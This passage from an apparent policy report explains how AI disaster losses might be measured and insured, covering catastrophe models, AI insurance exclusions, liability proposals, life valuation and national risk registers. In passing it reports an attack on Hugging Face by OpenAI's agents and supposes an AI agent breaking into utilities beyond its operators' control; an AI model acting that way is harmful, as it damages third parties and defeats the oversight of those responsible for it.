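Analysts who compare events from different years also have to adjust for inflation. Swiss Re Institute converts each loss into dollars at the year-end exchange rate for the year it happened, then adjusts it for US consumer price inflation. A threshold fixed at $1 billion becomes easier to reach as prices rise. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion will buy what about $744 million buys today.

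Adjusting the threshold for inflation would only partly solve this. Insured losses from natural catastrophes have grown by 5–7% a year after inflation since 1996, and at 6% a year, losses double in about twelve years. Swiss Re Institute attributes more than 80% of the long-term rise in weather losses to growth in exposure, such as new houses in fire-prone areas. If more businesses come to depend on the same few AI systems, a given AI failure will also cost more each year.

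### Small sums and large losses

A dollar total gives the most weight to places where property is expensive. The earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 killed around 4,500 people and caused about $12 billion of damage. The Los Angeles fires killed 30 people and cost more than four times as much. In Swiss Re Institute's figures for all disasters in 2025, Asia had 71% of the dead and missing but 30% of the economic loss, while North America had 3% of the dead and missing and 57% of the loss.

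One remedy is to divide each loss by the size of the economy that bears it. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimate that Hurricane Melissa caused $8.8 billion of physical damage in Jamaica, about 41% of the country's GDP. The Los Angeles fires cost under 0.2% of American GDP. The remedy works less well for whole continents. Swiss Re Institute puts Africa's losses at 0.07% of GDP, compared with 0.41% for North America. One possible reason is that losses are harder to record in Africa, because much of the data comes from insurance claims and very little property there is insured.

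Another approach is to weight each person's loss by income, because a dollar matters more to a poorer person. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, a dollar lost by someone on $2,000 a year counts 40 times as much as one lost by someone on $80,000. The British Treasury's manual suggests a steeper rule, which raises the ratio of incomes to the power 1.3 and gives a weight of about 120 in this example. World Bank economists who accounted for who bears the losses estimated that yearly disaster damage of about $327 billion hurt people as much as a $520 billion fall in consumption would.

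An insurer can't use the weighted number to work out what to pay, nor can a government use it to work out what to borrow, so analysts would have to report it beside the ordinary total. But the choice of whether to weight losses can determine whether a disaster meets a legal threshold. Suppose criminals use an AI model to empty the accounts of a million people who each live on $2,000 a year and have saved $400. The loss is $400 million, less than half of the state threshold, although every victim has lost all their savings. With a weight of 40, it equals a loss of $16 billion to people who live on $80,000 a year.

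## Could an insurer's catastrophe model price an AI disaster?

Insurers price hurricane and earthquake risk with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible events and the claims each would cause. Insurers could build a similar model for AI failures, but nobody has the loss records to check it against. In late 2026, one of the few policies for AI errors covered at most $50 million, a twentieth of California's $1 billion threshold.

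### From a storm to a claim

Insurers used to estimate their worst case with rules of thumb, such as doubling the largest loss on record. The Actuary's *Insights* traces the catastrophe-modelling industry to the failure of those rules. Doubling a past loss gives no probability and doesn't account for houses built since.

A modern model has four parts, which NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, calls hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial. The hazard part is a catalogue of simulated events, each with a yearly frequency. The exposure part lists the insured buildings, their locations and their rebuilding costs. The vulnerability part converts the wind at a building into damage, and the financial part applies the terms of the policy. According to the Society of Actuaries (2026), early models had no separate exposure part, and modellers added one as insurers' records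 of individual buildings became more detailed.

For example, a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild might have a policy with a $10,000 deductible (the part the owner pays first) and a $300,000 limit. If a storm destroys 20% of the house's value, the damage is $80,000 and the insurer pays $70,000. If a stronger storm destroys 90%, the damage is $360,000, but the insurer pays only $300,000 and the owner pays the other $60,000. The analyst repeats this for every building and every storm in the catalogue, then adds up the insurer's share for each storm.

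### Five storms and one curve

A real catalogue has thousands of events, but five storms are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an insurer covers houses along one coast, and at most one of the five strikes in any year.

| Storm | Chance per year | Insurer's loss ($ million) | Chance of a loss this large or larger | Chance × loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major hurricane, direct hit on the city | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
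| Major hurricane, landfall further down the coast | 0.004 | 600 | 0.006 | 2.4 |
| Moderate hurricane | 0.010 | 200 | 0.016 | 2.0 |
| Weak hurricane | 0.034 | 50 | 0.050 | 1.7 |
| Tropical storm | 0.100 | 10 | 0.150 | 1.0 |

The fourth column gives the loss exceedance curve, which the insurance data company Verisk calls an exceedance probability curve. It is an F-N curve with money in place of deaths, and the analyst builds it the same way, from the worst event down. (F is a frequency and the insurer's curve gives a probability, but for rare events the two are almost equal.)

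The last column adds up to $9.1 million, which is the average annual loss. AIR Worldwide, Verisk's modelling business, defines this as the yearly loss to expect on average over many years. Like expected fatalities, it equals the area under the curve.

The 1-in-200-year loss is the loss at which the curve falls below a yearly chance of 0.005. The yearly chance of losing $600 million or more is 0.006 and the chance of losing more than $600 million is 0.002, so the 1-in-200-year loss is $600 million. The tail value at risk is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years. In 1,000 years, the worst five would on average include two with a direct hit, at $1,000 million each, and three with a $600 million loss, so the tail value at risk is (2 × 1,000 + 3 × 600) / 5 = $760 million.

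The same measures work for deaths. The table applies them to the invented chemical plant with five possible accidents, the worst of which kills 400 people.

| Measure | Insurer's storms | Chemical plant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $9.1 million | 0.051 deaths | What does the hazard cost per year in the long run? |
| 1-in-200 loss | $600 million | 3 deaths | How bad does a year have to be to rank among the worst 1 in 200? |
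| Tail value at risk | $760 million | About 6 deaths | How bad are those years on average? |

An insurer needs the average annual loss to set its premiums and the 1-in-200 loss to decide how much capital to hold. The European Union's solvency rules require enough capital to survive a year that bad. A 1-in-200 loss has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year, and about a 14% chance of this happening at least once in 30 years.

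The 1-in-200 loss does not depend on the size of rarer losses. If a direct hit on the city cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the 1-in-200 loss would still be $600 million, but the average annual loss would rise to $13.1 million and the tail value at risk would double to about $1.56 billion. Similarly, the chemical plant's 1-in-200 toll is three deaths, however many people its worst accident would kill. The British criterion for 50 deaths concerns accidents 25 times rarer than the insurer's cut-off, so an analyst who used that cut-off for AI would leave out most of the disasters that regulators worry about.

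### How well have the models predicted?

The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) says the models are "not tools to forecast the future", because they simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events without predicting which will happen. Checking a 1-in-200 estimate directly would take centuries of losses, but the average annual loss is easier to test.

S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* lists AIR's modelled averages for insured losses worldwide as $106 billion for 2021, $123 billion for 2022 and $133 billion for 2023. Guy Carpenter (2026), a reinsurance broker, puts the actual losses at $131 billion, $147 billion and $104 billion. The modelled averages were below actual losses in 2021 and 2022 and above them in 2023, and the three-year totals differ by less than 6%. The match is partly luck, since Guy Carpenter's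 figures include the war in Ukraine and leave out events under $100 million.

Estimates for individual events have been much further off. When Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast in August 2005, modelling firms' early estimates of the insured loss mostly fell between about $10 billion and $25 billion. Private insurers eventually paid around $41 billion. The models had simulated the wind better than the flooding of most of New Orleans after levees failed, or the higher prices builders charged because so many owners needed repairs at once. NAIC calls these price increases "demand surge" and says that models can now include them.

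Modellers had a century of storm records for the region that Hurricane Katrina hit, but their largest errors still came from a chain of events that the models had covered poorly. Most of the chains of events that could occur in an AI disaster are also ones that models cover poorly.

### Cyberattacks, the nearest case

Modellers have adapted the four parts to cyberattacks. The catalogue holds events such as a long outage at a cloud provider, the exposure is a list of companies instead of houses, and vulnerability is the cost of each day offline. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) describes an early study in which Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube built a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of standard cyber policies and gave each of 23 catastrophe scenarios a frequency and a severity. Interrupted business made up 92%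 of the insured cost of a long cloud outage and 94.4% of the cost of widespread data loss through a leading operating system. Lost time also accounts for most of the loss in real digital disasters.

The models' estimates differ a good deal. In 2023 Guy Carpenter compared three of the models, from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS, using its own records of 1.8 million policies. According to Carrier Management (2023), estimates of the whole market's 1-in-50 loss ran from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion, with the highest 4.4 times the lowest, and estimates of the 1-in-200 loss ran from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, with the highest 2.1 times the lowest.

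Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* describes the models' closer agreement about the rarer event as counter-intuitive. Policy limits may explain it, because they cap what insurers can lose and estimates bunch together near the cap. If so, the agreement shows little about how large a severe cyberattack would be.

Singh (2024) reports that companies' revenue and industry were among the main sources of disagreement in Guy Carpenter's updated comparison, which suggests the vendors differ about which companies are vulnerable. *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*, from Insurance Insider, reports a later estimate of up to $46 billion for the 1-in-200 loss, 38% more than a year earlier. The insurer Coalition objects that rough stand-ins for real data, such as revenue bands, can distort or inflate the simulated losses. Coalition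 has an interest in this argument because it uses a model built on its own customers' data.

Past losses cannot yet settle the disagreement. NotPetya, the 2017 malware attack, cost insurers a little over $3 billion, less than the lowest 1-in-50 estimate. But a loss with a 1-in-50 yearly chance has about a two-thirds chance of not happening in 20 years, so the absence of a larger one is weak evidence that the estimates are too high.

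Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has also published scenarios that estimate losses to the world economy. With the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, it modelled nine "systemic" events, each at three levels of severity across 107 countries. In one, a cyberattack on a major payments system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. Infosecurity Magazine gives a range from $2.2 trillion for the mildest version to $16 trillion for the most extreme.

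Lloyd's measured these losses as lost gross domestic product, so they aren't comparable with the vendors' figures for insurance claims. But they show how little of such an event insurance would cover. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) puts cyber insurance premiums at about $9.2 billion in 2022, so the scenario's loss equals about 380 years of premiums at that level.

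### Why AI is harder to model

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), describes the problem in detail. Several of its authors work for insurers or brokers, who would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

The most basic difficulty is the lack of loss data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI subscriptions, finds no historical data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly losses are correlated, and recommends borrowing estimates from cloud outages and faulty software updates. Those are reasonable analogies for an AI service that stops working, but poor ones for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

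Many companies rely on the same few AI models, so it matters how strongly their losses are correlated. Trout and colleagues report that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of business use. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1-in-100 yearly chance of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year on average and about $19 million in a 1-in-200 year. If the errors all come from one shared model, so that either every company has a loss or none does, the average is still $10 million, but the 1-in-200 loss is $1 billion.

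The worst case for a modeller lies between these two. Suppose the companies' errors are independent, but the shared model also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of failing everywhere. The average rises to about $11 million and the 1-in-200 loss stays at about $19 million, but the tail value at risk rises to over $200 million. An insurer that looked only at the first two figures would miss the danger.

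Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but an insurer in Florida can balance them with earthquake policies in Japan. Spreading policies across regions doesn't protect against a fault in an AI model that companies in both places use. According to Trout and colleagues, the danger is reduced because most developers of AI products keep a backup from another provider, and each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. These safeguards offer less protection against a flaw common to all current models, or against a court ruling that suddenly makes thousands of companies liable. American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine.

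Deliberate mass attacks are a different problem because they depend on the plans of a few people and so have no steady rate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from Baruch Berliner's 1982 criteria, under which an insurable loss should be random, with a probability and severity that can be assessed. Burglary is deliberate too, but insurers cover it because there are many burglars and their number changes slowly.

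AI also changes faster than claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. A pricing model based on claims from two years ago would be six doublings out of date, a factor of 64. They propose that underwriters test each system directly and use the results in place of a claims history:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

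Suppose an AI agent handles a million customer requests a year, and one request in ten million leads to a loss, averaging $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the underwriter multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 for a risky sector and by 1.5 for accumulation (the chance that many customers claim at once), and wants a 10% margin, the premium is $50,000 × 1.8 / 0.9 = $100,000.

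Tests of the agent can help estimate the probability, but estimating the accumulation factor requires a catastrophe model. If an insurer used a factor of 1.5 when the right one was 3, it would charge half the premium it should. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same provider, and they doubt that more than fifty people in the world study failures among interacting agents full-time.

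Their main reason for optimism is nuclear power. They cite evidence that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite having little data, probably because the insurers' own engineers inspected the plants. But reactors of the same design change little over decades, while an AI provider can replace its model several times a year.

### What insurers were selling in late 2026

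Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites an estimate by Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes it. Customers and insurers therefore find out whether a loss is covered when somebody makes a claim.

Insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the Verisk unit that writes standard policy forms, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion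 forms that insurers have filed.

In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found the exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Marsh, the largest broker, objected in a letter to insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

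Cyber policies are an exception so far. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, finds that insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions for them. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, so the victim of such an attack would probably have cover. The company that ran the agents may not, because its cyber policy would not automatically pay for damage to others. Its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which may be hard to show when software acted alone.

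A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Start-ups in this market include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Trout's employer), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in coverage for errors by AI models. Trout and colleagues think the largest corporate users will need ten to a hundred times that.

AI developers may need even more cover. Insurers who specialise in AI told the *Wall Street Journal* (in an article carried by the Hindustan Times) that the biggest companies' potential liabilities run to tens of billions of dollars, if not hundreds. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". These insurers have a reason to describe the need as large, but anyone can check that the limits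 are low.

How a policy's limit applies also depends on what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. An AI policy could raise the same dispute if one faulty dataset caused a thousand similar errors at different companies. Trout and colleagues suggest that the contract should specify which errors count as one event.

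### Compulsory cover and public backstops

A developer has little reason to insure against harm that nobody can make it pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a state policy report, argues that insurance will probably not work without legal liability. California has moved away from liability. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), its governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm, and the law he signed in 2025 limits penalties to $1 million.

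Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a fixed cap, whether or not it was careless, and it would have to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem, in which a company cannot pay more than it has and so has little reason to prevent larger losses. It also turns a vague future cost into an annual premium. This matters because the companies leading AI development may be those that most underestimate the danger.

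Trout also expects insurers to act as regulators. Nuclear insurers inspect reactors with their own engineers. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up a body that once shared its unheeded warnings with a utility's board, and the chief executive left as a result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that under a mandate aimed at catastrophes, waiting to see what happens would be too costly for an insurer, so the insurer would have to study how disasters could happen.

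Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance and doubt that making developers pay for harm is the best route to safety. Trout and colleagues concede part of the point, since cyber insurers long relied on yearly questionnaires that customers often answered wrongly. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, objects in a paper whose abstract LexBlog reprints that many victims already have health or other insurance, so strict liability would make customers pay twice for the same protection. This objection applies better to ordinary injuries than to a disaster so large that the victims' own insurers would fail.

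For harm that no insurer could cover, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the risk of that catastrophe. Suppose one in 100 such accidents would become a disaster costing $1 trillion that nobody could pay for. The court would then add $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. If it thought the ratio was one in 1,000, it would add $1 billion.

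*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) includes that sensitivity among its objections. Courts would have to guess at the ratio, and developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their systems safer. Such damages would also be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.

Trout prefers a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each training run according to its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. A payment formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward respondents whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest. Part of the money would pay for safety research. The fees would improve on the nuclear precedent, where the government's charge depended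 only on a plant's maximum power and so did not reward operators for other precautions.

A government agency would still have to decide how bad each disaster would be, so the scheme needs a unit of harm. Suppose the experts put the chance that a training run leads to a million deaths at 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per death, the fee would be $1 billion. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts implies a rate of $100,000 per death, which would make the fee $10 million.

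Two American laws show how a government can share the cost of a disaster with insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues credit this arrangement with encouraging private insurers to enter the market. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover and construction projects stalled. Trout and colleagues call this program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

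They want a similar structure for AI, with an insurer jointly owned by the developers, bonds sold to investors, and government backing. They estimate that private markets could strain to cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. By Guy Carpenter's count, insurers worldwide paid at most $147 billion a year for major catastrophes in the 13 years to 2025, reaching that figure in 2022 and 2024.

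### What a premium leaves out

If insurers did sell such cover, the premium would be an incomplete measure of how dangerous a developer is, because it would reflect only what the insurer expects to pay, plus its costs and profit. Harm to people with no policy of their own and no realistic way to sue would not affect it. If criminals used an AI model to defraud people in a poor country who could not bring a case against the developer, the developer's liability insurer would pay nothing, so a rising chance of such frauds would not raise the premium.

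An insurer's expected loss also excludes any losses beyond its capital. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion of capital sells a developer unlimited cover against a disaster that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year. The expected harm is $10 million a year if the disaster would cost $10 billion, and $10 billion a year if it would cost $10 trillion. In either case the insurer loses its $2 billion and fails, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. With a $50 million limit on the policy, its expected loss would be $50,000 a year.

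An article in Noema makes the same point about the developer. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was larger. Trout deliberately accepts a similar effect in his cap on liability, because he thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less work on AI without making them more careful.

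Public money would raise the limit on payouts but not remove it. The two lower tiers of the Price-Anderson scheme hold about $13.5 billion. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the typical toll in Righetti's model of engineered epidemics, that would be $5,400 per death. A government could pay more by borrowing or raising taxes, but the taxpayers would be survivors of the same epidemic. Trout notes that the government could not pay in an existential catastrophe either, which is a reason to collect the fees he proposes before the training run.

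## Do the harms have to be reduced to one unit?

An insurer can put every harm into dollars because it counts only the losses somebody will claim. A government choosing between a flood wall and a vaccine must weigh deaths and illness too. It can convert every harm to money or to years of healthy life, or keep each kind of harm on its own scale. It doesn't need a common unit if one disaster is worse than another on every scale. If one is worse on some scales and less bad on others, somebody has to decide how much of one harm outweighs a given amount of another.

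### The value of a statistical life

Economists convert deaths to money using the value of a statistical life. Suppose a road improvement would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average it would prevent one death a year, though nobody knows whose. If each person would pay $142 for it, the group would pay $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life. Economists use surveys, or the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, to find out what individuals would pay.

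The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page it keeps up to date. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

British values are much lower. In 2002 a transport minister told Parliament that his department valued each death prevented on roads or railways at £1.14 million in 2000 prices (Hansard, 2002). Adjusted for inflation alone, that would be roughly £2 million today. The Home Office's figure of £2.2 million for a homicide is close to this and about a fifth of the American figure.

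The most common objection is that the value depends on income, since richer people would pay more than $142. Governments avoid valuing poorer citizens' lives less by using one figure for all their citizens, but AI developers have customers and potential victims around the world. If people in a country with a tenth of America's income would pay a tenth as much, an attack that killed 10,000 people there would count as $14.2 billion, against $142 billion for the same attack in the United States.

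What people pay for their own safety also doesn't show whether others may endanger them. Suppose a company could spend $2 million to remove a 1-in-10 chance that one bystander dies. A cost-benefit analysis that values a death at $14.2 million would reject the precaution, because its expected benefit is only $1.42 million. The bystander could object that nobody asked her and that the company keeps the $2 million.

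The method is weakest for very large losses. At the rate of $142 for a 1-in-100,000 risk, a person would pay $1.42 million to escape a 1-in-10 risk of death, which is more than most people own. If economists asked instead how much money people would accept to take on that risk, many would refuse any amount. For eight billion deaths, the method gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. The rate still works for tiny changes in risk. Cutting everyone's risk by 1 in 10 million would be worth $1.42 each, or a total of $11 billion, which the world could afford.

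There is also a danger in not putting a money value on harms. In January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped estimating the money value of the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent. The agency considered its past estimates too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved, but the turbine rule that introduced the change has no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

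Carrier Management reported that W. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method, called it unprecedented to assign zero value to expected lives saved. Harvard's Salata Institute argues that even a range as wide as $500 million to $1 billion is more useful than no figure. Estimates of AI harm are far less certain than estimates for air pollution, but an analyst who leaves them out of a money total for that reason is in effect counting the harm as zero.

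### Converting everything to health

Years of healthy life are a more natural unit when most of the harm is death and illness. Analysts can add the two using disability weights, and a victim's income doesn't affect the result. But stolen money and damaged property have no disability weight, so an analyst has to estimate how much health the money could have bought.

British public bodies disagree about how much money equals a year of full health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) reports that the health department used the Treasury's £70,000 for a quality-adjusted life year, while NICE, which decides which treatments the health service should offer, generally used £20,000 to £30,000. A £1 billion theft therefore equals about 14,000 years of full health by the department's figure and 33,000 to 50,000 by NICE's.

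The department used the £70,000 per year of full health when it valued the health benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million, or roughly 6,000 such years. At NICE's rates, those years would be worth only £120 million to £180 million. Using a health unit therefore still requires an exchange rate with money, and a different rate can change whether a policy is judged worthwhile.

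### Britain's seven dimensions

National risk registers keep separate scales for different kinds of harm. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each, officials imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

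The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists seven dimensions of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The government gives each risk a single impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), which depends mainly on the most severe consequences across the seven. Level 3, "moderate", covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

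Likelihood also has five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because threats from people change faster. The 5–25% band therefore means about 1–6% a year for a pandemic but about 2.5–13% a year for a cyberattack.

AI has no position of its own on this grid. Officials class it as a "chronic" risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assess chronic risks by a separate method. In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

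AI does affect the scores of other risks, since the departments responsible for those risks must show how AI makes sudden emergencies worse. The 2026 edition adds several risks that AI could aggravate, including interference in democracy, a failure of digital systems like the global outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Officials rated the water attack as moderate, with a likelihood of 5–25%, but raised their rating of an accidental failure of the water supply to catastrophic. The score therefore depends heavily on how large an event they imagine.

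### The eighteen Dutch criteria

Dutch analysts use more scales. They start from six national interests, which the public-health institute RIVM lists in English as territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. Under these are 18 criteria, each with five classes from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). The method is in Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), and the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) keeps the resulting risk analysis as part of its government-wide framework. Three of the criteria have simple numerical boundaries:

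| Class | Deaths | Seriously injured or chronically ill | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 10 | Under 10 | Under €50 million |
| B | 10–100 | 10–100 | €50–500 million |
| C | 100–1,000 | 100–1,000 | €500 million–5 billion |
| D | 1,000–10,000 | 1,000–10,000 | €5–50 billion |
| E | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion |

The death count includes suicides and later deaths from disease, and covers residents of the Kingdom wherever they die. Costs cover a five-year period and include lost business.

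Some criteria need no natural unit. Analysts score a breach of computer systems by who was breached, and score the damage separately. A breach of a vital provider, such as an essential utility, scores C. It rises to D if the attacker had a political or ideological motive or if many providers were hit, and to E if both are true. It falls one class if the victims have some control over how long the breach lasts. An AI agent that broke into many vital providers by itself would presumably have no political motive, so the breach could not score above D, even if the agent's operators had lost control of it.

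*Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024), a Dutch threat analysis, examines how AI affects the same national interests. It includes discriminatory outcomes, which neither deaths nor dollars capture, under social and political stability. Its main conclusion is that AI very likely strengthens existing threats, which is similar to the British view that AI makes other risks worse.

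### Three invented disasters

The choice among these methods matters most when the disasters are very different. Suppose a regulator has to rank three. An engineered virus causes an outbreak that kills 20,000 mostly elderly people, who lose 12 years of life each. An attack on infrastructure causes a long power grid failure that kills 200 people, who lose 40 years each. A wave of mass extortion threatens two million people with fake images, and 20 victims with 50 years left to live kill themselves. The other victims suffer for half a year with a disability weight of 0.1.

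| Disaster | Deaths | DALYs | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 20,000 | 240,000 | $40 billion |
| Infrastructure attack | 200 | 8,000 | $100 billion |
| Mass extortion | 20 | 101,000 | $3 billion |

The outbreak ranks first by deaths, followed by the attack and then the extortion. The extortion moves ahead of the attack when the harms are measured in DALYs, because 2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 adds 100,000 years to the 1,000 from the suicides. The attack ranks first in dollars, and the extortion ranks last.

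How much of the extortion's $3 billion counts as a loss depends on a convention, because the criminals now have the money. Under the UK Treasury's manual, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials should count money lost to public-sector fraud as a loss with no matching gain to the fraudster. Treating the extorted money as an ordinary transfer would remove most of the $3 billion from the total.

Combining the last two columns requires a price for a healthy year. If that price is v dollars, the outbreak costs 240,000v + $40 billion and the attack costs 8,000v + $100 billion. The two are equal when v is about $259,000. The attack costs more at the British value of £70,000, which is far below $259,000 at any recent exchange rate, and the outbreak costs more at the $500,000 that Goldstein and Lee used for American COVID-19 deaths. The extortion would overtake the attack only if a healthy year were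 worth more than about $1.04 million.

So the two countries' customary values lead to opposite conclusions about which disaster is worst, though the arithmetic is correct in both cases. A regulator who published only the total would hide the one judgement the ranking depends on.

### Adding the probabilities

The ranking so far concerns severity alone. Suppose the outbreak has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the attack 1 in 500 and the extortion 1 in 2. Multiplying gives the expected harm per year:

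| Disaster | Chance per year | Expected deaths | Expected DALYs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 24 | $4 million |
| Infrastructure attack | 1 in 500 | 0.4 | 16 | $200 million |
| Mass extortion | 1 in 2 | 10 | 50,500 | $1.5 billion |

The extortion now ranks first in all three units. It causes the greatest loss of both healthy years and money, so it would stay first whatever price was put on a healthy year. The regulator could therefore put it at the top of the list without settling what a life is worth.

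The order of the outbreak and the attack still depends on the unit, since the outbreak is ahead in deaths and DALYs and the attack is ahead in dollars. But for the outbreak to rank second overall, a healthy year would have to be worth $24.5 million. A rough exchange rate is therefore enough here, although the regulator needed a precise one when comparing severity alone.

The extortion's lead in deaths is fragile, however. If the outbreak's chance were five times higher, at 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, both would cause ten expected deaths a year, and experts disagree by more than a factor of five about engineered epidemics. The lead in DALYs is much safer, because the outbreak would have to happen about once in five years to match it. In dollars, the attack would match it if it happened about once in 67 years.

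Averaging is also a choice. If the regulator squares each death toll to give extra weight to large accidents, the outbreak scores 40,000, the extortion 200 and the attack 80, which puts the outbreak first again. Catastrophe aversion can thus overturn a ranking on which all three units agree.

American state laws would probably not cover the disaster with the largest expected harm. Its 20 suicides fall below the threshold of 50 deaths, months of anxiety may not count as serious injury, and two million separate threats are hard to describe as a single incident.

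### Do the weights come back?

Separate scales still involve some of these judgements, because the boundaries between levels imply how one harm compares with another. In the Dutch table, the boundaries for deaths and costs equate one death with €5 million in every class. Serious injuries have the same boundaries as deaths, so 500 people in intensive care and 500 deaths both score C. In the British register, the upper limit for "moderate" allows two casualties for each death, and pairing 200 deaths with costs of hundreds of millions of pounds implies somewhere between £1 million and £5 million per death.

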